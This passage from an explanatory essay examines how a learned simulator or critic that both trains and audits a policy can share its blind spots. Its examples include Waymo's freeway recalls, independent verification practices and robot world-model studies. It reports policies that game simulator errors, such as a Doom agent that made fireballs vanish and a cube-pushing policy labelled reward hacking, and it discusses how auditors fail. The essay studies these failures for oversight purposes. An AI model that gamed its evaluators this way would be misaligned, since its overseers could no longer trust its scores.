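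New faults can spread in the same way. A rising score also becomes harder to interpret when the policy and the auditor change together, because the driving may have improved or the Critic may have become more lenient. Developers can partly separate the two explanations by having the new Critic grade the old Driver, though this doesn't reveal errors that both versions of the Critic make.

The argument most relevant to blind spots is that real data will correct them. The cup company in the earlier example never checked its simulator against real lifts, whereas Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. If the fleet covers three million miles a week, an error that shows up once in ten million miles will occur about every three weeks. Few outside auditors could collect evidence at that rate. However, the error has to occur on a public road before anyone can learn from it, and someone then has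 to recognise it. A crash is hard to overlook, but a Critic that doesn't recognise a lane closure may not flag a car that drives through the lane without hitting anything. The company may then hear about the error only from a passenger or the police.

### Penalties for uncertainty and the advantage of hindsight

One proposal for making a shared model safer is to have it estimate its own uncertainty and to subtract a penalty from the score of any behaviour for which that uncertainty is high. In the earlier example of 100 equally good policies, half of them unfamiliar, subtracting 2.25 standard deviations from each score would bring the best score in each group down to about zero on average, and the unfamiliar policies would lose most of their advantage. The same penalty could make the audit more cautious. But both uses depend on the model's uncertainty estimates being higher where its errors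 are larger, which by definition is not the case in a blind spot.

Another argument, which applies mainly to language models, is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Most people find it much harder to solve a sudoku than to check a completed one. If the same is true of a language model, it could catch many of its own mistakes by judging its answers afterward. Waymo's Critic has a comparable advantage because it can review a recorded drive, while the Driver had to act in real time. Reviewing afterward should help most with mistakes caused by haste or limited computing power, and less with those caused by a false belief about the world, since the same model would have the same belief during the review.

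### The objections of Cummings and Koopman

In February 2026, Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reported criticism from Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. She called it "the ultimate in hubris" to rely on simulated data both to build a world model and to check it, and predicted that the practice would lead to deaths. She argued that developers can find out whether a world model is good enough only by testing, and that the industry isn't testing enough.

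Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that even the best simulators can't anticipate every hazard. He added, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

Waymo replied that its safety record shows far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. It also said its world model was the most realistic yet on its internal benchmarks. Waabi, another self-driving vehicle developer, defended its simulator with tests that pair simulated drives with real ones.

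The safety record does answer part of Koopman's question, because it comes from real roads and doesn't depend on the Simulator. But it describes how earlier versions of the Driver performed on average. A company deciding whether to release a new version needs to know whether the Simulator and Critic evaluate that version accurately, and it can't learn this from the old record. An average can also hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone, a car could mishandle every construction zone and barely change its overall crash rate, especially if most of those mistakes don't cause a collision.

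Cummings's sharpest criticism applies to a developer who both builds and validates a world model on simulated data. As Waymo describes it, its design doesn't rely on simulated data alone, because the outer loop begins with real driving. Her complaint about the amount of testing is harder to dismiss. Neither the December nor the August post reports how often the Simulator's and Critic's verdicts are right on the road, which outsiders would need to know to judge the argument that real data corrects shared errors.

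### The freeway recalls of 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June, describes the first incidents. On April 11, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

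The remedy was new software, which all the affected vehicles had received by June 29. According to the amended NHTSA report dated July 2, the software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

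The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a new recall list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), so the last three incidents came after that fix as well.

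On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said this had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

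Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers reported on November 30 that it still had no final remedy.

The published filings do not establish why the cars behaved this way. Both versions of the June report leave the "Description of the cause" field blank. Their description of the defect offers two possibilities: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, adds nothing about the cause. The wording Wilkins quotes from the November filing, "improperly recognizing and failing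 to avoid" closed lanes, also describes the failure without explaining it.

None of these documents mentions the Simulator, the Critic or the foundation model. A shared blind spot is one possible explanation, since a model that represents closures poorly could have trained the Driver badly and then passed the repair. But the fault might have been in the Driver alone, or the Simulator might have represented the May closures well and the October ones badly. An entirely separate auditor could also have missed the problem. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how the Simulator depicted such closures before each release and how the Critic graded the Driver's behaviour in them.

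The recalls are more relevant to the argument that real data corrects errors. Real driving exposed the problem, apparently before anyone was hurt. But cars were still entering closed lanes almost seven months after the first incident in Phoenix, so exposing the problem had not led to a lasting correction. Waymo's general account of its outer loop implies that the June software passed through the Simulator and the Critic before release, though no filing confirms this. If it did, their approval was not enough to show that the repair would work on the road.

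NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into whether another of Waymo's fixes, a software update from late 2025, failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Before lifting the freeway ban, California's regulator wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

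## The case for a separate auditor

People who build a system tend to repeat their own mistakes when they check it, a problem engineers dealt with long before anyone trained a policy in a learned simulator. Makers of software for spacecraft and other critical systems use independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a separate team examines the work. The main reference is IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE. Under the current edition (IEEE, 2025), these checks are meant to determine whether a product meets its written requirements and does what its users need.

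### Three kinds of independence

Technical independence means that the checking team has taken no part in development, forms its own understanding of the problem and uses its own test software. This removes bugs in the developer's test tools and mistakes that come from the developer's habits of thought, but not mistakes in anything both teams rely on.

Suppose the cup company from the earlier example hires a second team, which writes a new simulator but trains it on the same recordings. Nearly all of those recordings show successful lifts, so they contain few if any rim pinches that slip. Because of this gap in the data, the new simulator will probably predict that a cup pinched by the rim stays put, even though different people wrote its code.

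An older edition of the standard, IEEE (2004), even allowed the checking team to share the developer's simulation if a separate one would cost too much. But the team first had to test the shared tool for errors that could hide faults in the system. This would be demanding with a learned simulator, because the team would have to find out which actions the trained policy favours and then try them in the real world.

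Under managerial independence, the checking team belongs to a separate organisation, chooses what to examine, and reports its findings without the developer's approval. The developer can't steer the audit towards cases it expects to pass, or hold back a bad result. At the cup company, such a team could notice that the arm now pinches the rim in 90% of lifts and insist on trying that grip on a real tray. But this authority doesn't give the team any knowledge that the developer lacks, so if nobody suspects the grip, the team may still approve it on simulated evidence.

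Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the checking budget. The developer then can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding, though financial independence doesn't remove technical errors by itself. A chapter on independent verification and validation (IV&V) from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, recommends wider checks when an undetected error would have serious consequences, especially if the software has changed a lot and deadlines are critical. It adds that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to check less.

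NASA's software handbook lists the same three kinds of independence as the key parameters of IV&V. *SWE-141*, NASA's rule on which projects must have IV&V, covers the agency's top category of projects, which includes crewed missions, and second-category projects whose payloads have one of the two strictest risk classifications. Senior officials can add others. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance considers requests to relax the requirement. According to SpaceRef's *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program*, a summary of an inspector general's review, the Office of the Chief Engineer selected the projects each year, so the developers didn't make the choice.

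In the handbook, NASA also reports that problems came to light well into operations on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, although its best engineers had worked on both. It says that fresh methods, tools and perspectives reveal faults that could endanger a crew. This is the programme's account of its own value, and it gives no count of the faults. The original engineers might have found some of them by looking again.

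Simulation developers were slower to adopt independent checking. Arthur and Nance (2000) noted how little concern their field showed for it in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, which is subtitled "a recipe for failure".

### One cause that stops the backup too

Nuclear engineers study shared failures in machinery. A reactor may have two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood or a bad batch of seals can stop both. In the 1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple way to allow for such common-cause failures, the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the chance that a pump fails when the plant needs it, and let *β* (beta) be the fraction of those failures whose cause also stops the other pump. Then

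chance that both fail = *βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen at the same time by chance. The table uses an assumed failure rate of one in 100 for each pump.

| Arrangement | *β* | Chance that every pump fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps with no shared causes | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two identical pumps | 10% | 1 in 925 |
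| Three identical pumps | 10% | 1 in 999 |
| Two pumps of different design | 1% | 1 in 5,050 |

A third identical pump adds almost no reliability, because the causes that stop the first two together also stop the third. Changing the design of one pump helps far more, provided the new design cuts *β* to 1%.

For rare failures, *β* nearly equals the error correlation *r* in the earlier formula for false agreement. Analysts with no data on a particular plant often start with a *β* of about 10%. Gorbett and colleagues found a much higher average correlation, 0.26, between language models from different families, though comparing pumps with language models may not tell us much.

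Training a policy involves a search for errors in the model that trains it, whereas nobody at a power plant searches for conditions that will stop the first pump. The more useful figure for an AI audit is therefore how often the second safeguard fails once the first has failed. For the two identical pumps, that is about 11%.

Nuclear plants usually guard against shared failures with a backup that works differently from the main system. In February 1983, two identical circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor at Salem, New Jersey, both failed to open on an automatic signal, and the operators had to shut it down by hand. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that requires plants of this type to have separate equipment, different in kind from the normal shutdown system, to start the backup water supply and stop the turbine. The rule requires this difference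 only "from sensor output to final actuation device". It removes design and maintenance faults that the two systems might share, but it allows both to use the same sensors, so a false reading can still affect both.

Backups can also share a part that nobody thinks of as part of the backup. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators. Three of the 13 were air-cooled, so they didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave destroyed. Two of these survived the flood but were useless because the water had reached their electrical panels. The third kept running and supplied power to cool two of the six reactors.

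### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking those models was a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The guidance keeps the older letter's idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. The experts need the skill to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed, since managers could otherwise ignore correct findings.

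Effective challenge can remove an assumption that the developers never questioned, but it can't supply missing data. If every loan record comes from years of rising house prices, the reviewers will see the same mild losses the developers saw. The Federal Reserve addresses part of this problem by advising banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including any reliance on common assumptions, data or methods that could impair several models at once. It also recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes, which would expose the gap in the loan records, though only after house prices had fallen.

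The 2011 letter said that, in general, people with no responsibility for a model and no stake in its approval should validate it. The new guidance puts less weight on this separation and says that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the whole approach as more proportional and less prescriptive. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance.

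It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a learned credit-scoring model but not a chatbot or the language model that grades the chatbot. The regulators have promised to ask for information on banks' use of such systems "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

### Three proposals for AI

The easiest way to reduce shared blind spots is to audit a policy with a different model from the one that trained it. This removes errors peculiar to one network, such as a judge's bias toward its own phrasing. If the two models share data or a rubric, errors from that source remain. Even models developed separately may have some of the same blind spots. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by students working alone failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

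A stricter proposal is to keep the auditor's verdicts out of training. In the earlier example, a separate auditor missed 33 of the 100 unsafe behaviours that remained after training, but the 67 it flagged were a clear warning. If the developer then trains the policy against those verdicts until the auditor flags nothing, the policy becomes safer, because only 33 unsafe behaviours remain, but the next audit by the same model will find none of them. The auditor has become a second trainer, and the developer needs another auditor to find what is left. Keeping an auditor out of training preserves the value of its warnings, but the auditor still misses those 33 behaviours.

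The most demanding proposal is to give the audit to an outside body that collects its own evidence. A testing laboratory could buy the cup company's robot arm and run it on the laboratory's own trays. Its staff would see cups slip for themselves, so the gap in the company's recordings would no longer matter. The laboratory would still miss failures too rare to show up in its trials. It would also miss cracked cups if it, like the company, counted only dropped ones.

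### What Illinois will require from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, which requires outside audits of some AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts it with the California and New York laws, which have no such requirement. The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

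Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to please the developer. This falls short of financial independence as the IEEE defines it, which requires someone other than the developer to control the budget.

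The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's own published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

The auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed its framework even if that framework relied on one language model both to supply the training reward and to grade the safety tests. The audit is much better suited to catching a developer that claims to have run tests it skipped. Frameworks must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Those assessors could gather their own evidence, but the Act doesn't set a minimum for how much.

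Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the audit duty covers.

### Physical limits

Some auditors are not trained on data, so they can't inherit a learned model's errors. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) needs 75 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second each second, plus another 15 metres if it takes half a second to react. A few lines of ordinary code can therefore reject any plan that puts the car within 90 metres of a stationary obstacle at that speed. The calculation uses basic mechanics, not the world model's predictions.

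The independence of this check depends on how the distance is measured. If it comes straight from a lidar pulse, the check shares almost nothing with the learned model. If a neural network has to recognise the obstacle first, any obstacle it misses won't trigger the rule. Waymo's validation layer may have the same weakness.

A physical limit also works only for hazards that can be measured. Speed and gripping force are easy to measure, but a closed lane may be physically empty, and no formula gives the meaning of a police officer's gesture. Because the limit has to cover the worst case, it will sometimes block a safe plan.

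### Proof checkers and the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a program with no learned components can check an AI's entire argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The kernel is therefore unaffected by how persuasive an argument is, whereas a language-model judge might accept a mistaken argument because it is persuasive.

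On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read it all carefully, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled, that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main math library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two separate tools matched it to the theorem in Alpöge's code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got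 the same file for the checkers to read.

Claude also helped check the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to run a series of checks on all 175,187 modules. One of the checkers, con-leche, is largely Claude's work. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote it under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

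One family of models produced the work and built the check, which looks like the arrangement that a separate auditor should prevent, but nobody has to trust Claude's judgement at either point. Lean's official kernel verified the proof about con-leche, and that kernel and other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. A mistake by Claude in either proof would have had to get past programs that Claude did not write.

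De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a false proof passed two separate checkers in July 2026 because each had its own, unrelated bug. Paulson (2026) says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he doubts that storing huge proofs for rechecking is worth the burden. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he thinks the real remedy is a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit checker bugs unless someone had asked it to.

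The harder problem is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers. The statement would compile, but it would be false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

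That slip would be noticed, since nobody could prove the false statement. A true statement that covers less than people suppose is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. Xena reports that of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. One of the papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

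Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it was already in a library that experts had reviewed.

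A written proof and its formal version can also differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. Lean checks only the formal proof, so a successful check doesn't show that each step of the written one is right.

The same limitation would affect a formal proof about a robot. A mathematician could prove that the cup company's arm never drops a cup in the learned simulator. The theorem would be true and the checker would accept it, but the arm would still drop about 45 in every 100 cups on a real tray. For the proof to be useful, someone would have to confirm that it accurately describes the real fingers, cups and friction.

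### What separation costs

A separate audit takes money and equipment, and the auditor may have less of both than the developer. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, to look at 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, so he couldn't compile the code until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Other people can repeat that check on their own machines, but an auditor who borrows a developer's computers to test an unreleased model may be the only outsider who ever runs the test.

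Access is often more limited than this. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a model it buys from a vendor. In Illinois, the auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may insist on supervised conditions, such as reading on its premises and limits on notes and copies. Developers have good security reasons for these conditions, since stolen model weights could do serious harm, but the conditions make it harder for the auditor to discover a flaw that the developer's own documents don't mention.

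Waiting for an audit can also delay a useful or safer product. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate most models before first use, but it accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is done. In that case, it expects the bank to limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois does not delay each release, but a developer may release several models between audits.

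Auditors may also know less than the developers. The Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Many of those experts have probably worked for the companies they would audit and may share some of those companies' assumptions. An auditor without such ties is less likely to share the assumptions but more likely to misunderstand the system. NASA's experience with the Shuttle suggests that newcomers can still find faults that excellent engineers have missed, although those newcomers were software specialists with years of practice at this kind of review.

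The older traditions keep these costs down by saving the most thorough checks for the systems that could do the most harm. IEEE 1012 sets requirements according to a system's integrity level, NASA's rule exempts many smaller missions, and the bank guidance calls for the most rigorous oversight of the models that matter most to the business. At NASA, officials outside the project help decide which systems get the most thorough checks, while each bank classifies its own models.

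## Does a simulator judge correctly the policies trained inside it?

A separate audit is worthwhile only if the shared model would have evaluated the policy incorrectly. Researchers can check this for learned simulators by running the same policies in the simulator and in the real environment and comparing the scores. In the best-known early comparison, the simulator's scores matched the real ones poorly.

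### The agent that put out fireballs

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a neural network to predict what happens next, and then trained the agent entirely inside the network's predictions.

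The agent found behaviour that worked only in the simulator. In some simulated games, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it fade by moving. The agent's input included the simulator's internal memory, which probably made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained five agents in the simulator, each at a different *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They then tested all five agents in the real game.

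| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. Across the five agents, the correlation between simulated and real scores is about −0.9. That figure slightly overstates the failure, because the simulator ran at a different temperature for each agent. Still, a developer who chose the agent with the highest simulated score would have released the one that did worst in the real game.

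More randomness helped for two reasons. First, it kept the monsters firing. At a low temperature the simulator almost always continues with the most likely next moment, so a monster that isn't firing tends to stay that way. The simulated monsters could get stuck like this, and the agent learned to keep them stuck. Second, at a higher temperature a trick that depended on one quirk of the simulator would work in one game and fail in the next. The agent therefore had to learn to dodge the fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15 the simulated game was harder than the real one, which is why the agent did better in reality. At 1.30 it was so hard that the agent learned less.

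Noise is a limited remedy, though, because it can only make an outcome more common if the simulator already gives that outcome some probability. If the cup company's simulator gave a slipping cup no chance, a higher temperature would do little to make one slip. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed scores from the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting, since the simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises.

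### Grading policies that learned elsewhere

Simulators have improved greatly since 2018, and several recent ones grade robot policies well. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to robotics in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The adapted model takes a starting image and a series of planned arm positions, and generates video of what happens next from four camera angles. The researchers used it to grade eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People marked each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The full study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

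Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low. The Doom simulator made the opposite error. Underestimating success is safer in an audit because it would lead a developer to reject good policies more often than to accept bad ones.

Choromanski and colleagues also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image editor to add soft toys, change the background or introduce an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86. Veo was worse at comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, where all of them did badly.

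The same method turned up dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop while scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. A simulator can be useful for finding dangers even if nobody fully trusts it, because a real trial can confirm each one. But when it finds none, the developer has no specific finding to confirm and has to rely on the simulator's result.

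Two studies from late 2026 report even closer agreement. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma et al., November 2026) describes a simulator trained on 30,110 hours of robot recordings. The researchers ran eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in PrimeSim and in LIBERO, a widely used set of robot tasks with a conventional physics simulator. LIBERO stood in for reality, and the policies' success rates there ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, with a correlation of 0.99. Its estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 7.0 at most.

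A second learned simulator in the same test did worse. Its correlation with LIBERO was 0.91, but its estimates for the strongest policies were too low. The three best policies succeeded 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0% of the time in LIBERO. The errors that Davies and colleagues report imply that the simulator's estimates for them were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which ranks the best policy last of the three.

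In October, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*WoVR+*, 2026) compared their simulator with a physical robot. They tested two policies on each of three tasks, running each policy 120 times on the robot and 120 times in the simulator for every task. Each simulated run started from the opening camera images of a real run. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.97.

All three studies used the simulator to grade policies that had not been trained in it. The Veo policies and PrimeSim's eight policies learned from human demonstrations, and Zhou and colleagues made their comparison before they trained any policy in the simulator. So none of these policies had had a chance to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The cup company's simulator would also have done well on such a test before the arm came to rely on the rim pinch.

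### What a high correlation can hide

An error that affects every policy equally doesn't change the correlation, so even a simulator with a correlation of 1 could be wrong about whether a policy meets a fixed safety threshold.

A wide spread of policies also makes ranking easier, because a policy that succeeds 29% of the time is easy to tell from one that succeeds 85% of the time. Developers more often have to choose between two versions from the same training run, which may be only a few points apart. By the rule given earlier, a simulator whose largest error is 7 points is certain to order two policies correctly only if their true success rates differ by more than 14 points. PrimeSim did better than this guarantee, but the eight policies were chosen to be clearly different.

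Because some tasks are harder than others, a simulator could achieve a high correlation across the six pairs in WoVR+, such as the reported 0.97, by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it were not much good at telling which of two policies is better at a given task. Zhou and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.94, which with six items corresponds to one swap between neighbours in the order. That is a small error overall, but if it involved the two policies for the same task, a developer relying on the simulator would choose the worse one.

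A simulator can rank policies well even if its physics is poor. Davies and colleagues tested PrimeSim on WorldSimProbe, a set of tests for robot simulators. One test checks whether the arm and the objects move correctly when the robot pushes, pulls, shakes or drops something. PrimeSim scored 37.1 on it, while none of the five rival simulators scored above 25.0. But that was less than half the 85.7 PrimeSim scored for not inventing contact. Policies trained on demonstrations mostly repeat familiar movements, so a simulator can grade them well without getting every interaction right. A policy trained in the simulator can drift towards interactions that the simulator gets wrong.

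In the earlier study of simulated running and walking, a frozen world model misranked many pairs of policies after they had trained against it. PrimeSim is a different kind of simulator, but this result suggests that its 0.99 might not hold for policies trained inside it.

### Near misses that look like successes

A robot often fails by a small margin, as when the gripper closes slightly to one side of a cup. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that video models used as simulators, such as Cosmos-Predict 2, often generated video of a successful grasp when given the movements from one of these near misses.

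To fix this, they trained the simulator on near misses as well as successes, with roughly 50 of each for every new task. Across eight tasks, the generated video then matched the true outcome 88.5% of the time on average. Leaving out the near misses cut the match rate from 92% to 60% and from 90% to 66% on two LIBERO tasks, and from 90% to 54% on one real-world test. Weak policies produce many near misses, so a simulator that turns near misses into successes will tend to overrate the weakest policies most.

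Even the improved simulator had errors that a policy could exploit. One task was to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training in the simulator, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the simulator got the positions wrong. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. They show it in example videos but don't count how often it happened.

They then ran the trained policy on the real robot, added the new recordings to the simulator's training data, and trained the policy again from its original starting point. The table gives success rates on the physical robot.

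| Stage | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in the simulator | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After the first round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After the second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The cube policy improved in the first round even though it had also learned to exploit the simulator, so real improvement in a policy is not evidence that the simulator evaluates it accurately. The rates come from about 30 runs per task, which is enough to be fairly sure of the overall gain but not of how much of it came from the second round.

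For the two physical tasks, Liu and colleagues show progress during training with curves that come from inside the simulator. They measured real success only after each round, so a reader can see that the policy improved, but not whether the simulator's estimate moved away from real success during training.

### Who grades the simulated video

Training in a simulator also requires a way to decide whether each simulated attempt succeeded. In World-VLA-Loop, a small addition to the video model does this, so the same network generates the attempt and grades it. Liu and colleagues compared this built-in grader with Qwen3-VL, a separate general-purpose vision-language model, on the same generated videos. In three tests, the built-in grader matched the true outcome 88%, 90% and 94% of the time, and Qwen3-VL matched it 84%, 58% and 84% of the time.

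This supports the argument that a shared model may represent a task better than an outside model. However, the separate judge had no training on these tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some training might have improved it. They also point out that the built-in grader's verdicts mostly agree with the generated video. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the verdicts and the video come from the same internal representation of the scene.

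Replacing the grader can't fix errors in the simulated video. If the simulator generates video of a cube sliding into the dustpan when the real cube would have missed, even a perfect judge of the video would call it a success. Similarly, the people who scored the Veo videos could correct mistakes in reading the video, but they couldn't see what the real robot would have done.

### Following the gap during training

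*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracking the simulator's accuracy while a policy trains inside it. The paper defines hallucination as a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes, such as a grasp that works in the simulator but fails on the robot. Most of its measurements use LIBERO in place of the real world.

They first recorded 1,500 attempts by the starting policy and trained a simulator on them. They then trained the policy in this simulator and plotted its success rates in the simulator and in LIBERO. The simulated rate could keep rising while the LIBERO rate lagged behind. They next recorded 1,000 attempts by the partly trained policy and updated the simulator with them, after which the two curves followed each other more closely. The theory of exploitation predicts this pattern, but the paper doesn't calculate the size of the gap or test whether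 it would have kept growing without the update.

A further experiment suggests that the source of the new recordings matters more than their number. Jiang and colleagues varied the simulator's training data and measured the resulting policies' average performance across two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Recordings used to train the simulator | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training in the simulator) | 50.0% |
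| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the partly trained policy | 82.5% |

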